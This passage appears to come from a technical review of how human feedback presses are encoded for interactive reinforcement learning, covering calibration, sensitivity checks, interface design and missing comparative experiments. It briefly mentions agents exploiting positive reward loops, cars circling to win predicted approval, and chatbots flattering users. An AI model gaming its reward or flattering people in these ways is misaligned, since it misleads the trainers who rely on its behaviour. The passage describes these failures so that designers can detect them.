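| Approval added up as reward (COBOT) | wants total approval maximised | a number for each response, and γ | usually 0 | yes | positive circuits |
| Predicted next response (TAMER) | has already considered long-term effects | a number for each response, and the reaction delay | ignored | no, it relies on the trainer's foresight | can't find a new route when the old one is blocked |
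| Labels (Advise) | judges each action right or wrong, with independent mistakes | C | ignored | only through the task's own reward | repeated or outdated judgements look almost certain |
| Labels and silence (SABL, I-SABL) | keeps to one feedback strategy | ε, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ (I-SABL infers these two) | evidence for or against the action | only with a list of possible goals | treats an absent trainer's silence as a judgement |
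| Advantage (COACH) | compares each action with the agent's current behaviour | step size, reaction delay and length of trace | no change | mostly through the trainer's foresight | a press gives the sign of the advantage but not its size |
| Ordered grades (R4) | gives better behaviour higher grades on average | enough ratings from each person | leaves out unrated clips | yes, through the learned reward | very different rewards can fit the same order |

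### Five checks, in order

#### Calibrate on known actions

Before training starts, the designer can have the agent perform a scripted mixture of correct and incorrect actions and record the responses. In the dog-and-rat game, 80 runs would take less than three minutes. A reward-focused trainer might produce these counts:

| Response | After 40 correct actions | After 40 incorrect actions |
|---|---|---|
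| Approval | 34 | 2 |
| Disapproval | 0 | 4 |
| Silence | 6 | 34 |

The trainer made 2 mistakes in 40 explicit responses, an error rate of 5%. They did not respond to 15% of correct actions and 85% of incorrect ones, so each silence is worth ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, close to the −1.82 in the log. Loftin and colleagues estimated strategies in much the same way, from the share of correct and incorrect actions without a response. They estimated errors from explicit responses only, because they could not observe a silent trainer's judgement. In a large study on Mechanical Turk, the average error rate was 3.4%, less than half the volunteers' rate.

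Eighty actions are enough to identify the strategy more reliably than the error rate. With 2 mistakes in 40 responses, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. But the two rates of silence differ by 70 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20.

A clear gap between the two rates is a reason to use an encoding that learns from silence, but if they are similar, the designer should ignore silence. If nearly half the explicit responses are wrong, no encoding will help much, and the designer should look at the controls and instructions first. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first, and another had trouble with timing. To check for late responses, the designer can match each response to the action one step earlier. If the error rate falls sharply, the agent needs to allow for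 delay, as TAMER does.

People may not respond to a scripted agent as they would to a learner. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave similar feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or was giving a fixed performance. However, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Trainers also judge an action by what the agent did before, so it makes sense to include a few known actions in later parts of the session.

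#### Change the numbers

The next check is to retrain the agent on the same log with different values for the responses. In the example, when silence counts as 0, the agent chooses B only if a disapproval is worth more than −2. At −3, B's average is 0 and A's is still 0.25, so the agent switches to A. It also switches if disapproval stays at −1 and silence is worth more than 1/3.

Multiplying every value by ten mainly tests the step size, so the designer should change the values relative to one another. Results can also vary by chance between runs, so each setting needs several. The equivalent test for a categorical encoding is to vary ε, μ⁺ and μ⁻ within the range the calibration allows.

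If reasonable alternative numbers lead to different behaviour in situations that matter, the policy depends on a number the designer made up. The designer should measure that number or switch to an encoding that doesn't need it, such as labels for two responses or ranking for several grades. If the policy stays the same, the choice of numbers is probably harmless, though the encoding could still be wrong in other ways. For example, if the encoding ignores silence, A scores higher than B in the log whatever penalty the designer assigns to disapproval.

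#### Look for positive circuits

An agent that adds up approval needs a further check, because even a perfectly consistent trainer can create a positive circuit, a loop of states that the agent can repeat to gain reward. In a small task with predictable moves, the designer can reverse the sign of every learned reward and run a standard shortest-path algorithm that detects loops with a negative total. In a large task, the designer can more easily let the trained agent run well past the usual finishing time and check whether it keeps returning to the same states while its total reward climbs.

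A circuit does harm only if repeating it gives the agent a higher return than finishing the task, so the designer should compare the two returns at the agent's discount factor γ. If the circuit's return is higher, the designer can lower γ, treat the task as continuing, or treat the feedback as labels instead of reward.

#### Compare the two halves of a session

Every encoding that keeps old feedback assumes that the feedback's meaning has not changed. The designer can check this by comparing the rates of approval, disapproval and silence between the two halves of the session. These rates have to be calculated separately for correct and incorrect actions, because total approval will rise as the agent improves even if the trainer's habits stay the same.

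In Loftin and colleagues' second volunteer study, participants used the same strategy in both halves of 76 of 83 sessions, a slightly higher share than in the first study. Even so, one participant tolerated mistakes at first and gave up to five rewards for each success, then began to punish mistakes once the dog "had 'learned' what the correct action was". Both the number of presses and the meaning of silence changed during that session.

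The remedy depends on what changed:

- If silence became more common after both correct and incorrect actions, the trainer may have stopped paying attention, and the agent should ignore silence from then on.
- If it became more common only after correct actions, the trainer is probably satisfied. The agent should estimate the strategy again from recent responses.
- If the trainer now disapproves of an action they used to approve of, their standards may have risen. COACH or an encoding that favours recent labels would suit them better.

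If A's six silences in the example log all came after its two approvals, they would look more like satisfaction than rejection, even from a trainer who began as reward-focused.

#### Measure success without using approval

Finally, the designer needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the feedback, such as how often the robot reaches the water or whether an answer passes an expert's check. Knox and Stone's circling cars would have counted as a success if they had been judged only by predicted approval.

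Testing a reward model on more labels from the same source isn't enough to check it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change in standard quality measures.

If approval rises but an independent measure of success stays flat, the designer should show the trainer what the agent now does. If the trainer says "that isn't what I meant", the encoding distorted usable feedback, and a different encoding may help. If the trainer likes the behaviour but it scores poorly on the independent measure, as with chatbots that flatter their users, the fault is in the approval rather than the encoding.

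### Removing ambiguity from the interface

Some of the ambiguity an encoding has to resolve comes from the buttons. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat each response as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the agent. The log should therefore also record what the trainer could see and which buttons were available.

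#### A button for having no opinion

With only two buttons, a trainer who is undecided looks the same as one who has left the room. Adding a "no opinion" button distinguishes the two. The button needs no separate theory because its weight, like that of silence, is calculated from how often it occurs after correct and incorrect actions in the calibration phase.

The evidence for such buttons comes mostly from systems in which people compare two clips. The interface in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* had separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell", since judging two clips equal is different from being unable to judge them. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) included "About Equal" as an answer and had the robot learn from it. They also chose questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict but the person could give with confidence. This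 rules out asking whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because nobody can see the difference. Users found the chosen questions easier to answer, and the robot learned faster.

A feedback format that is easier for users doesn't always lead to better learning. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users found choices with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than a sliding scale, but the scale performed significantly better overall.

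*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets people choose among a language model's answers or reject them all, and it assigns rejection a reward of 0. A positive reward therefore means that an answer is acceptable, whereas ordinary comparisons show only which of two answers is better.

#### Asking for a response

Prompting the trainer reduces silences, but the extra answers may be less informative. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot carried crates to and from them. Participants could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a pop-up to say whether the robot had kept enough distance. The pop-up appeared after every third delivery to the conveyor belt for 21 people, and the other 23 opened it whenever they wished.

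| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

Prompting people for feedback added no detectable mental effort, but volunteered feedback was a much better match for how safe people said they had felt. When prompted, some people who would otherwise have stayed silent may simply have pressed thumbs-up.

The design may exaggerate the difference. The prompts arrived just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a good mood, and because the robot stopped automatically, the distance was always literally "sufficient". The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, which removed the most extreme cases of silence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a compulsory answer means the same as a voluntary one.

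#### Telling trainers what the responses mean

Cederborg and colleagues tested instructions about silence with their Pac-Man volunteers. Everyone first judged two recordings with no guidance about silence. Half then heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half that it could have done better. They judged the same recordings again, mirrored so that they would look new. These are the agent's average scores with each set of labels:

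| Instruction | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| None about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means it could have done better | 459 | 410 |

The second instruction made almost no difference. Treating silence as approval worked better even after people were told that it meant the opposite. The study therefore doesn't fully support the claim for which Zhang and colleagues cite it, that an agent has to adjust its interpretation of silence to match the instructions. A designer who gives such an instruction should calibrate afterwards rather than assume that people followed it.

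Giving people a separate way to express encouragement can work better than a rule. Cederborg and colleagues cite a study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a button just for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward button to encourage.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements fit the algorithm's assumptions. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward, and others that they prefer the one with better decisions. Training people to judge by either standard worked well, but when they applied it to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one of the two standards, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question takes less effort than training, but it had significant effects only for some standards in some settings. These were comparisons between clips, so the results may not carry over to a trainer pressing keys while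 a robot moves.

### Comparisons on the same human data

A few studies have encoded the same human feedback in more than one way. Cederborg and colleagues compared three interpretations of silence. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on each participant's ratings and compared R4 with an earlier method, but both methods use graded ratings. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of converting the same 0-to-10 scores. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining the same trained models with a task's reward.

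None of these studies compares all the main interpretations of a press. Loftin and colleagues came closest to comparing numeric and categorical encodings with human trainers, but each dog had its own training session, so a trainer whose dog learned badly had different behaviour to respond to. That is a fair test of a whole system, but it can't separate the effect of the encoding from that of the feedback each dog happened to receive.

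Broader comparisons use programs rather than people as trainers, and their results don't always agree. Shah and colleagues ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning ten times each on a ten-by-ten grid, giving rewards, correct-action labels or advantages as feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER struggled with rewards and advantages. In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, however, Q-learning failed when it received approval for each correct action. Metz and colleagues, who compared six types of simulated feedback, called for studies with people to find out what biases real feedback has.

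Several authors have pointed out specific gaps:

- *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls it unclear how COACH compares with versions of TAMER that also use a task reward or an actor-critic design.
- *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) considers it an open question whether people prefer to give TAMER's kind of feedback or COACH's.
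- *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* predicts that COACH's updates will have little effect once a policy is nearly certain, which would make a bad habit hard to correct, but leaves the comparison with its own method to future work.
- MacGlashan and colleagues suggest trying COACH in a chat room like COBOT's, where feedback faded.
- Bahrpeyma asks whether other methods become unstable because they treat feedback that depends on the agent's skill as reward.

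The missing experiment would collect feedback from many people on a multi-step task, then use that same log to train agents with each of the main encodings. For COACH, the log would also have to record how likely the agent was to take each action at the time, because COACH's updates depend on those probabilities. A second stage would need new trainers to give the agents live feedback, since a fixed log can't show whether people would change their feedback once an agent began repeating the same loop of actions.
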